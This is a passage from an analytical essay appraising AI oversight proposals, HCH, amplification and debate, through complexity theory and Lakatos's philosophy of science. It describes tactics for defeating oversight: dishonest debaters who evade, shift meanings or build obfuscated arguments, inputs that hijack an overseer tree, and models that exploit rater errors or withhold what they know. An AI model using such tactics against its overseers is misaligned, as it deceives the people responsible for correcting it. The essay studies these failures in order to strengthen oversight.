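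Suppose the program runs for 10³⁰ steps and H is asked what state it ends in. H asks what state the program was in one step earlier and which symbols were near the place in memory it was reading, then applies one rule of the program and reports the result. Whoever receives H's questions does the same for the step before. Each person handles only a few symbols and some short numbers, since even 10³⁰ has only 31 digits. In the earlier proof for weak HCH, each person copied the program's whole memory into the next question, so the proof covered only programs that use a modest amount of memory. In strong HCH, people can store the memory as a chain of pointers and read only the links near the current position, which lets them simulate any program that eventually stops.

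The proofs assume that H can solve every problem in P and can consult the model during training. They also assume that the model can be as powerful as necessary and that training finds the optimum, which for amplification is a model that perfectly imitates H assisted by that model. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if H has a strategy under which every optimal model correctly solves every problem in that class. H need not be able to check the answers. The results are lower bounds, so either version might access larger classes than the proofs show.

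The tree also has to be very deep, because simulating 10³⁰ steps takes a chain of 10³⁰ people. Irving and colleagues matched amplification to PSPACE by allowing only a polynomial number of levels, and dropping that limit raises its power to EXP. The ten-level tree that Christiano's reader asked about could follow only a few steps of a program in this way.

Readers of the first post questioned its assumptions. One argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so nobody could build the optimal models in the theorems, and a safety argument about those models would not cover the ones people do build. The reply was that it still helps to know what a method leads to at its optimum, as it does for learning algorithms with convergence proofs. Another objection was to the assumption that people can solve every problem in P. People can solve tiny cases of problems that are intractable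 in general, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

H's role in the proofs is a larger difficulty for the programme. H applies one rule of a program without needing to know what the program is for, like the person in the Chinese Room. If somebody had written the program to mislead, the tree would carry out the deception. The theorems make the decomposition premise precise for questions that a program can settle, and prove it under their assumptions. But the tree includes people for their judgment, and the theorems don't show that H's judgment influences the result.

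### Imitation or approval

Training X by imitation is limited because the team must be able to write a good answer before X can copy it, even when judging one would be easier. In approval-based training, X proposes an answer and H scores it with the help of copies of X. Christiano defined an ideal version of each method. In the imitation version, a prediction algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the same predictor. In the approval version, which he called max-HCH, a reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for the output that a person with the same kind of help would rate highest.

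He expected max-HCH to be about as capable as its underlying algorithm, but thought the imitation version probably would not be. Christiano and colleagues trained by imitation in 2018 but suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward.

The complexity theorems do not separate imitation from approval as training signals. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* lets H work out an answer first and then score the model's answer by its distance from H's own. The highest-scoring model is then a perfect imitator, so approval has no advantage over imitation. The new content is therefore the empirical prediction that approval should produce the better system where recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. Researchers can test this by training the same model both ways on the same tasks.

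Training on approval also rewards a model for whatever its raters overrate, as ordinary training on human ratings does. A model trained to imitate gains nothing from a trick that H's team would never write. Moving from imitation to approval therefore makes the programme's error premise harder to satisfy, because training now favours outputs that exploit H's mistakes. Christiano noticed a related trade-off, in which a more guarded H makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect H's interests.

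### How much each person should read

People can also be misled by what they read, and a long message gives a manipulator more opportunities to mislead them. This led to a choice between two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer reads as much as an ordinary person can take in during a session. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only a short message and answers it using rules that developers worked out beforehand.

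Short messages are attractive because developers can list them all. A 1,000-word vocabulary allows a million two-word messages, and 100 reviewers could check the reply to every one if each took 10,000. There are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible pages of 300 words, too many for reviewers to ever check a meaningful share.

However, a model that imitates replies to tiny messages cannot learn much about what H values. It is supposed to learn corrigibility instead, a disposition to help its users and accept their corrections. Many rounds later, that disposition would lead a far more capable system to find out what its users want. The aim thus narrows from copying H's values to preserving a willingness to help.

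Translation is harder when messages are small. An experienced translator chooses a word partly from a feeling for the whole sentence, developed over years of reading, and cannot write that feeling down as rules for someone who sees two words at a time. Critics concluded that amplification could be safe with small inputs or competitive with large ones, but perhaps not both.

Christiano replied that he wanted safe counterparts of particular machine-learning techniques and did not promise to match everything that people can do. He argued that learning from human translators raises a separate problem, because human behaviour is itself a potentially harmful source of data. Narrowing a claim this way can be an evasion in Lakatos's sense, because it removes a counterexample. Christiano's test for excluding a problem was whether it would also arise with a trustworthy human in place of the AI system.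 That test makes the exclusion less arbitrary, though it leaves the programme with less to predict. The claim that small inputs give safer systems at a tolerable loss of skill still has content, because researchers can measure both the safety and the loss.

### Random errors and majority votes

Even well-meaning people make mistakes, and one mistake can make a long chain of steps fail. If an answer depends on 100 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

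Christiano called the task of building a more reliable system out of less reliable ones reliability amplification. The simplest method is to ask several copies and take the majority answer. With three copies, a step goes wrong only if at least two of them do, which has the probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to about 97 per cent. Longer tasks need only a few more votes. For the 10,000 leaves of the hospital's software review, three votes per leaf would give a 5 per cent chance of no mistakes, five votes 91 per cent, and seven votes 99.7 per cent.

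All these figures assume that the copies err independently. Suppose instead that every copy makes the same mistake on one step in 200, and that each copy errs independently on half a per cent of the other steps. Each copy is still wrong on about 1 per cent of steps, so testing copies one at a time would not reveal the difference. With three votes, all 100 steps come out right only about 60 per cent of the time. A thousand votes would raise that only to 61 per cent, because voting cannot correct a mistake that all the voters share.

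Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes because they learned from the same data. If they choose their words without randomness, they will all give the same answer to the same question, so the extra votes add nothing. Rewording the question or using differently trained models may reduce the overlap, but neither helps when all the models learned the same falsehood. Voting also requires answers that can match. Copies can vote on whether line 212 of a program checks its input, but two good essays will almost never match word for word.

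Checking an answer against outside facts can catch errors that voting misses. In the shortest-path puzzle of the 2018 experiments, H asks X for the first stop on the way to a destination, then looks up whether a direct link to that stop exists. If it does not, H returns a question mark. H would notice an impossible stop even if every copy of X suggested it, because the lookup is always correct. There is seldom such a reliable lookup for judgments about strategy or the quality of advice.

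Reliability amplification adds more definite content than most changes to HCH. It gives exact predictions and replaces an H who never errs with one who errs at a known rate, which is how Lakatos expected a positive heuristic to work. The doubtful assumption is that copies fail independently, which researchers can test directly by counting how often copies fail on the same question.

### Attacks on the whole tree

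A particular paragraph might persuade H of something false every time, even if H is reliable on everything else. Voting among copies of H wouldn't prevent this, because a paragraph that fools one copy will usually fool the others. Christiano used the term "security amplification" for reducing this danger by building a system whose bad inputs are harder to find than those of its parts.

He proposed splitting every question so finely that each copy handles only a small piece of it, and called this meta-execution. An attacker who can show each copy only a few words has fewer tricks to choose from. Low-bandwidth oversight could therefore protect against deliberate attacks as well as honest confusion.

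The objection to it resembles the complexity proof for strong HCH. A tree that passes pointers around can run any program, so an attacker may not need to corrupt any individual copy. A long input could serve as a program that the copies carry out piece by piece, with each step looking harmless. This is similar to return-oriented programming in computer security, where an attacker who cannot add code to a system strings together fragments of code that are already there. Splitting the input may even make the attack harder to notice, because no copy sees enough of the input to recognise it.

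One response is to accept that any useful tree will have this power and hope that the bad inputs are rare or hard to find. Security amplification then becomes a claim about how long attackers need to find a bad input. If they need a week for one copy, they should need much longer for the tree. An experiment could compare the two. Until such experiments show that the tree is harder to attack, the change is at risk of being ad hoc₂, with new content that nobody has confirmed. The objection gives a specific reason to expect the opposite result.

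### Universality and Ramanujan's flashes of insight

Both intermittent oversight and the scoring of answers assume that the overseer knows at least as much as the model. If the overseer knows less, the model could recommend a bridge design it knows is unsafe, and the overseer would approve it. In its simplest form, universality is the claim that a large enough tree can answer any question that some other reasoner could. Christiano later made the idea more precise as ascription universality.

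The exact form depends on epistemic dominance. One reasoner epistemically dominates another if it takes into account everything the other knows, so that hearing the other's opinion would not improve its answer. Christiano also assumed that if HCH could simulate some computation with a budget of N, then HCH with a budget of kN should dominate that computation, where k is a small constant.

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* tests the claim against Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920), an Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them new. He credited his ability to his family goddess, and his methods were unlike those of his contemporaries. The post imagines an AI theorem-prover that reasons like him. If HCH is universal, it should be able to dominate this prover. The post gives no reason to expect explicit verbal steps to reproduce Ramanujan's intuitions, since no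 later mathematician has reasoned as he did, but it grants that such steps are enough to check his results.

The concession matters because the programme's core only requires people to judge claims, while universality also requires the overseer to recover what the prover knows but doesn't state. For example, the prover might have an accurate hunch that a formula fails for very large numbers and never mention it. An overseer who cannot recover that hunch cannot tell that the prover is withholding something.

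One reply argued that Ramanujan's insights were less mysterious than the legend. In a well-known story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to the right. With n between 50 and 500, what are x and n? Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. Setting the two sums equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, which can be rearranged as

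(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. The answer for the given range is house 204 on a street of 288. According to the reply, an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute. The reply also cast doubt on the story that Ramanujan recognised 1729 on the spot as the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways. Bruce Berndt, a mathematician who worked through the early notebooks, reported that Ramanujan had written this down before he went to Cambridge.

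The reply weakens the idea that Ramanujan's reasoning was different in kind, but it helps HCH less than it seems to. Anyone can split up an insight after seeing the solution. Also, according to the reply, quick recognition comes from hundreds or thousands of hours spent in one field of mathematics, while a person in the tree may have only a single day. The recognition can be one step if H has that training before the tree starts; otherwise, the tree has to replace years of practice with messages.

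Another reply accepted that HCH might match the prover but questioned how much computation it would need. HCH would have to work out how the prover functions and why its methods succeed, which could require new mathematical theory. The computation needed for this might grow faster than any fixed multiple of N, or even faster than any polynomial in N. Supervising a computation of a million units would take ten million units with k = 10, but a trillion if the amount needed grew with the square of N.

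A cautious version of HCH would reject any computation it cannot understand within kN steps. The commenter who raised this weaker version doubted that Christiano was proposing it. It would protect users from provers they cannot follow, but it would also discard some of the most useful provers, and researchers could measure how many.

Without that restriction, universality mostly restates the hope that overseers can know what their systems know. The claim about k adds something that could be false, since it rules out computations that take few resources to run but a great many to understand. It is hard to test, though, because someone must first decide what a computation "knows", and any failure could be blamed on that decision.

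### What kind of thing HCH is

Disputes about universality are partly disputes about the purpose of HCH. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes three ways of reading HCH and rules out a fourth, as an explanation of a natural phenomenon. Shimi argues that this reading fails because nobody can find enlightened judgments in the world to compare with HCH.

HCH can be a philosophical abstraction, meant to capture what people mean by enlightened judgment. Its evidence then consists of intuitions, for example that such a judgment draws on several perspectives and does not change without new information. Shimi's example of an objection at this level is Joe Collman's argument that a judge who cares about the world has reason to reward valuable information whether or not it answers the question. By the same reasoning, a benevolent H asked about train times might reply with a cure for cancer.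 If enlightened judgment is supposed to answer the question asked, HCH with a benevolent H may fail to capture it.

Read as an intermediary alignment scheme, HCH is a design for developers to approximate. Shimi compared it with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. That proposal gives a goal but no way to build it, whereas HCH also has a structure, so developers can ask how closely a real system could approach it and what that would require. Shimi placed Ought's experiments on splitting up reasoning under this reading, and noted that they test HCH's competence on the assumption that it is aligned.

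Finally, HCH can be read as a model of computation, like the idealised machines of computer science. The complexity theorems belong to this reading, as does a study by Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents. Demski replaced the human with a formal oracle that can answer questions about itself. This makes proofs possible, but Shimi thought that formalising a "reasonable" or "cooperative" human would be about as hard as formalising human values.

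In a Lakatosian appraisal, the reading of HCH determines which failures count against it. If a team cannot solve a puzzle by passing notes, that is evidence against HCH as a design but not as an abstraction, because a definition of good judgment can be correct even if nobody can carry it out. A theorem about R supports HCH as a model of computation but is little evidence of whether tired people can split up a transit plan. Shimi separated the readings to stop critics from applying the wrong standard, but defenders could abuse the distinction by presenting HCH as a design when they want credit for its promise and as an abstraction when the design fails.

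## Debate protocols and what they can decide

HCH is an ideal that nobody could run, but debate came with rules that two people and a judge could try at once. Irving and colleagues described the game in 2018:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads everything and picks a winner.
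5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Nobody assigns a debater a false answer to defend. The judge's instructions could be as simple as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. Once trained, a system can stop after step 2 and give its answer.

A speaker in a competitive school debate loses marks for ignoring an opponent's argument, but a debater in this game only has to expose one flaw, even if the opponent made five other points. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would find this unnatural, and that an emotionally convincing point might still sway them after the other debater had shown a different point to be misleading.

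### Turns as "there is" and "for every"

To work out what the game could decide in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with H, a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs yes or no. Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no.

- With no statements, the answer is H(q). This gives the class P.
- If Alice makes one statement x, the answer is yes when **there is** an x that makes H(q, x) say yes. This gives NP, with x as the short proof.
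- If Bob may reply with y, the answer is yes when **there is** an x such that, **for every** y, H(q, x, y) says yes.
- With more turns, "there is" and "for every" keep alternating.

Alice's turns correspond to "there is" because she needs only one statement that works, and Bob's to "for every" because her statement has to work against any reply he could make. The seating game between two hosts has the same form: there is a seat for the first guest such that, wherever the second host seats the next guest, there is a seat for the third, and so on.

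If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because a textbook result already turns every PSPACE problem into a formula with alternating quantifiers, which the debaters play out. The game can't decide anything beyond PSPACE, since a computer could try every possible debate in turn, reusing the same memory for each transcript.

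### Counting primes by halves

One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until a single number remains.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her split | True counts | Bob disputes |
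|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and then tests whether 15 is prime. Alice loses because 15 is 3 × 5. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but if a total is wrong, at least one of the two counts that add up to it must also be wrong, so Bob can always choose a wrong half. If she had claimed six and split the range truthfully, he would have had nothing to dispute.

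For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate needs 100 splits, whereas checking them one by one would take about 10³⁰ tests. The same halving works for any long computation without randomness. Alice gives the computation's state at the halfway point, and Bob disputes the first or second half.

The judge does little work because the debaters do so much. Alice has to know the exact count for each range, and Bob has to know which count is wrong. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes very roughly 10¹⁵ steps for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ and 10³⁰ for numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, while the number of splits only doubles. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so these step counts don't affect it.

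The theorem also lets the theorist choose a judge to suit the problem, while developers have to work with the judges they can find. It shows that a good enough judge exists, but it doesn't show whether people can judge well enough.

Irving and colleagues found a way to cheat in their own halving game. Suppose Alice simulates 1,000 customers, each with an even chance of buying something, and reports that all of them bought. Each step is plausible, so Bob can't point to a wrong one. He could object that 1,000 purchases in a row are too unlikely, but Irving and colleagues doubted that such an objection exists in general. The theorem would hold if the random choices were fixed in advance as part of the question. The researchers thought practical systems probably couldn't learn to play that version, and left the problem open.

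### Evasion and misleading frames

In 2019 a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other a worse one. The team wanted judges without expertise in the subject to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

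The first debates were free exchanges of text, and they did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The honest side is supposed to win by concentrating on the flaw in the other side's argument, but the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or answer with another question. In one debate, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, and the opponent asked what "varying" meant and then changed the subject.

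The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. Each debater gives a short argument of a few claims, then objects to parts of the other's argument. The debaters concede or challenge each objection they receive. The next round covers only one of the challenged objections, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

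Another dishonest tactic was to divide the problem up misleadingly and then make only true claims. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this framework did worse than one who could present their own case. The new rules therefore had both sides move simultaneously, each building an argument and attacking the other's. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a later addition to deal with true claims that together suggest something false. Each round now included the question of which answer its claims better supported, so the honest debater could argue about that instead of about a single claim.

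### Cross-examination

Narrower rounds also made it more effective for a dishonest debater to shift the meaning of a term, because a 250-character argument has no room to define every term. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the part under attack. The honest debater could explain the trick, but rarely clearly enough for a judge to follow in so few words.

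Barnes and colleagues answered this with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote its reply to the judge. The copy was saved before the later exchanges, so it can't fit its answer to the part of the argument now in dispute. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different replies, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

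People can't save copies of themselves partway through a debate, as software can, so the team suggested either bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement or replaying the debate from that point.

Cross-examination also extends what debate can decide in theory from PSPACE to NEXP. The seating plan for 2¹⁰⁰ guests at three tables shows why. Suppose Alice claims that a plan without quarrels exists. It would have about 10³⁰ entries, so she can't write it down. In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask where guest 17 sits and then where guest 912 sits, but Alice would hear both questions. If those two guests quarrel, she could put them at different tables and improvise the rest of the plan the same way.

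With cross-examination, Bob puts each question to a separate copy of Alice, saved before he asked anything, so no copy knows what he asked the others. If the copies answer consistently, their answers describe one fixed seating plan. If no good plan exists, that plan must put two enemies at the same table. Bob finds such a pair and asks a separate copy about each guest, and the judge checks that the two are enemies. If copies give different tables for the same guest, Bob can ask about that guest repeatedly and show two conflicting answers.

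As in the counting game, Bob needs unlimited computing power, this time to find one bad pair among 10³⁰ guests. Mathematicians have not proved that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, although most expect it to be. Still, a rule that the team introduced because of arguments about icebergs had a consequence for a different kind of problem, and Lakatos wanted changes to add content in this way. There is less evidence that cross-examination works in practice. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed promising in several examples, but warned that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

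### Loops and overconfidence

Debaters' tactics continued to prompt new rules in 2020. When the organisers chose at random which debater would pick the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. This change fixes a fault in the random choice, itself an earlier fix, and predicts little except that debates will end, so it comes close to Lakatos's first kind of ad hoc change.

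Probabilities caused more serious trouble. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the exaggerator wins 98 times in 100. The new rule scored debaters by how much probability they had given to what turned out to be true. With a logarithmic score, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points over the honest debater each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, the exaggerator finishes about 8.6 points behind.

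A related trick uses two claims, A and B, that together would refute the honest answer. The honest debater may know that at least one is false without knowing which. Giving each a 50 per cent chance of being true would seem to leave a 25 per cent chance that both are. Under the revised rules, the debater can say that A has a 50 per cent chance of being true and that, if A is true, B has no chance.

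The team also stopped asking judges whether a claim was true, because some claims are not clearly true or false. "The King of France is bald" is a standard example, since France has no king. Judges instead decided which of two answers was better.

### How little the judge has to read

None of these rules sets a known limit on how much the judge reads. The PSPACE theorem allows the judge any polynomial amount of work, which could take a person years. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the question and the transcript, to decide correctly every time.

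In one version of debate, the debaters argue about the judge's own reasoning. Suppose the judge's procedure for reaching a verdict is a circuit of about a million gates, each of which takes one or two bits as input and outputs one bit. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that the final output favours him. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks that gate.

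Naming one gate out of 2²⁰, or about a million, takes 20 bits. Checking the gate takes three more, two for its inputs and one for its output, for a total of 23. A circuit of a billion gates needs only 33 bits, because each doubling of the circuit adds one bit to the name. If Alice reports the wrong verdict, she must also have misreported at least one gate, just as one of her halves had to be wrong in the counting game.

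Debates in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a short hint that may depend on the question's length but not its content. The judge can't read much less if every bit of the question can affect the answer. Each bit's value determines which of two places the judge reads next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. Those places must include all n bits of the question, so ℓ must be at least about log₂ n. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits.

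Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the result with a question one million bits long, for which they say around 20 queries are enough, however complex the problem. That figure leaves out a constant. The number of bits the method above takes is still tiny, but it depends on the problem: 43 if the judge's circuit has n² gates, and 63 if it has n³.

The gap between this result and real judges is larger. Twenty-three bits is less than three letters of ordinary text, which is too little for a person to judge anything from. To rule on line 212 of the hospital's software, a reviewer has to read the whole line and know what it is for. Alice also couldn't write down the gates of a person's judgment, because nobody has a circuit diagram of it. And the verdict rests on one check, so no other check can correct a judge's mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several of these gaps as open problems,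 including debaters with limited computing power, judges whose workings are opaque, and questions about human values. They also ask whether debates between actual language models show the logarithmic growth, and until somebody tests that, the new content is mathematical.

### Was the guidance fixed in advance?

These cases suggest a positive heuristic in which researchers model the judge as a limited algorithm, ask what optimal play can decide, look for a way for the dishonest side to win, and change the rules to stop it. Lakatos required such a heuristic to exist before the changes it is supposed to explain, because otherwise a historian could find a plan behind any series of repairs.

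The first two steps were published in 2018. Irving and colleagues also named the idealisations in their model, a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power, and asked for more refined models, much as Newton knew that his first model of the planets was too simple. They also suggested some of the later rules, including simultaneous moves to remove the advantage of going first or last, and having debaters state their confidence in each point. They proposed graded scores to discourage a losing debater from gambling on a misleading argument.

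Barnes and colleagues credit cross-examination, which was not among these suggestions, to a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss. They settled on their working method only in the last quarter of 2019, after trying other subjects, other judges and a plan for statistical comparisons. They would run debates, try harder to break whatever worked, describe each failure precisely, and design a rule against it. They published this method before the 2020 update, so it could have guided the rules about loops and probabilities, but it may partly be an after-the-fact description of how they made the earliest changes.

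Irving's recollection fits this account. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described Barnes's experiments as a quick cycle of finding and fixing flaws, and theory as a way to write down a mathematical model of a future that nobody can yet test. But he was speaking more than six years later and knew how the work had turned out, so the interview is weak evidence of what anyone planned in 2018.

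The heuristic "change the rules when the dishonest side wins" could permit almost any repair, which would make it useless as a guide. The team's choices show that they followed a narrower rule, under which a repair had to help the honest debater while leaving the judge as limited as before. They could have raised accuracy by teaching the judges physics, but Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who passed a test of critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Cross-examination likewise takes place outside the main debate, so it uses little of the judge's time.

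Newton made his early changes without looking at the data, whereas OpenAI made most of its changes to the human debates in response to failures in actual debates. The team had also said that finding a question on which a dishonest strategy reliably wins would be a negative result. So the heuristic was partly fixed in advance. The idealised judge and the plan to replace the idealisations came first, and the routine for repairing rules developed during the work.

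The cycle stopped at the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, which the 2018 paper had marked for replacement. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the guarantee covers only MA instead of NEXP. MA is a class much like NP, except that the checker may use randomness. In their experiments, the same limit appeared as obfuscated arguments, which contained a flaw that neither debater could find.

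## Obfuscated arguments and the attempts to remove them

Barnes and her colleagues had countered most dishonest tactics in the physics debates by adding rules, but they found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. As Irving described it to 80,000 Hours, a debater could win with a false argument that sounded true and had so many parts that neither side could locate the mistake. The honest debater could only say that the argument was mush and probably wrong somewhere. The opponent could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it, which left the judge with a plausible argument and no specific objection to it.

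### A flaw that nobody can find

In arithmetic, a debater can sometimes be sure that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. If p is a prime other than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't identify its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this idea, can quickly show that a 600-digit number is composite, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number, and the RSA cryptosystem relies on this difficulty.

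*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of Barnes's that exploits this gap. Let x be the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into, say, ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false, but he would have to factorise x to say which. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked into ten again. After about 600 rounds they reach a single number, and the chance that Bob's guesses have led him to one of the two factors is roughly 2 in 10⁶⁰⁰.

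Alice doesn't have to be cleverer than Bob, since she can't factorise x either, and making her argument takes almost no effort. The judge is not at fault, because dividing x by a given number is easy. In the earlier game of counting primes, the theorem assumed that Bob had unlimited computing power, so he would factorise x and win.

Irving thinks it likely, though not certain, that amplification faces the same problem, as would any other method of scalable oversight that developers push beyond what people can reliably supervise. He explains that a model may be good at producing evidence for a claim but bad at finding the counterevidence that ought to defeat it, so the claim wins by default. Amplification has no dishonest debater, but it can still fail on the example of x. Suppose H asks 1,000 copies of X to look for a factor in one range each. No copy finds any, and each answers "no", which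 is the best guess for almost every range. If H combines these answers, he wrongly concludes that x is prime, even though no copy has lied and at least 998 of the 1,000 answers are correct. H would have done better to ask for the remainder test, but then he has to know which way of splitting the question is the bad one.

### Changing the protocol and keeping the core

On its face, this counts against the search premise, the part of the hard core that relies on AI systems to supply or search the tree of arguments. The tree for x exists, and a person could judge the decisive leaf in a moment, but the systems can't find that leaf. Researchers blamed two other assumptions behind the failed prediction, that debaters have unlimited computing power and that Bob must name the flaw, rather than conclude that supervision by small steps fails on some important questions. Irving told the interviewer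 that the true side could no longer count on an advantage "unless you have some different protocol" that avoids the problem. Blaming other assumptions to protect the hard core follows the negative heuristic, and Lakatos would have allowed it provided that the new protocols added something.

They mostly added theorems, and Lakatos had studied repairs to theorems before he wrote about research programmes. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) imagined a class discussing a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that begins by imagining the solid as a hollow shell of thin rubber, cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat on the blackboard.

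The pupils then find counterexamples. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The class could surrender and drop the conjecture, or insist that such monsters are not really polyhedra. Lakatos was more interested in two other responses:

- **Exception-barring** restricts the conjecture to cases that look safe, such as solids without hollows or holes, and does not ask which step of the proof went wrong.
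- **Lemma-incorporation** finds the step that the counterexample breaks and makes it a condition of the theorem. Neither the hollow cube nor the picture frame will stretch flat after losing a face, so the theorem now covers only solids that do.

Both can exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a ban on holes also rules out some solids that obey the formula, such as a cube with a square hole drilled through it, for which 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Someone who keeps adding conditions may end up with the empty theorem that the formula holds for every solid for which it holds.

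### Writing the whole argument down

In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate, a protocol that removes the recursion. Alice writes out her complete argument, down to steps that a person can judge. Bob names a wrong step, and the judge rules on that step. An honest debater with limited computing power can always win under these rules.

Alice's trick with x no longer works. Her full argument would have to list every number below x and confirm that it is not a factor, and she can't write 10⁶⁰⁰ lines. Anyone who claims that x is composite can write out the remainder test in full.

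However, the same requirement applies to honest arguments. For the hospital's appointment software, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe the general case in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. If every claim splits into q sub-claims and the tree has d levels, the human judge needs to answer only one question, but the time the protocol takes grows with qᵈ, which they call infeasible in most cases. A machine could probably write out all 10,000 leaves of the hospital's tree, but with ten levels instead of four there would be ten billion.

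This repair is close to exception-barring. Recursive debates had caused the problem, so the new protocol excludes recursion and leaves open which recursive debates are safe. The repair is not ad hoc₁ (a change without new content), because it adds a guarantee for debaters with limited computing power, which the 2018 theorem lacked. Nor is it ad hoc₃ (a change from outside the programme's own guidance), because the 2018 paper had already identified computationally unlimited debaters as an assumption to replace. The judge still doesn't have to read the whole argument, but the debaters can no longer go straight to one disputed branch and leave the others unwritten, which was much of debate's appeal. Li and colleagues concede that, after this work, it remained doubtful whether debate could split up very complex problems as originally promised.

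### Letting Bob be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, first released as a preprint in 2025, brings the recursion back. Alice, the prover, splits claims into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, never has to name a flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
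3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the sub-claims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities produces a verdict on the main claim. Alice scores according to how far the verdict differs from Bob's earlier estimate, but gains only if she named the right direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the bottom, the human judge's answer takes the place of the random draw.

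The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He thus gives the main claim no chance of being true and each sub-claim a 99 per cent chance.

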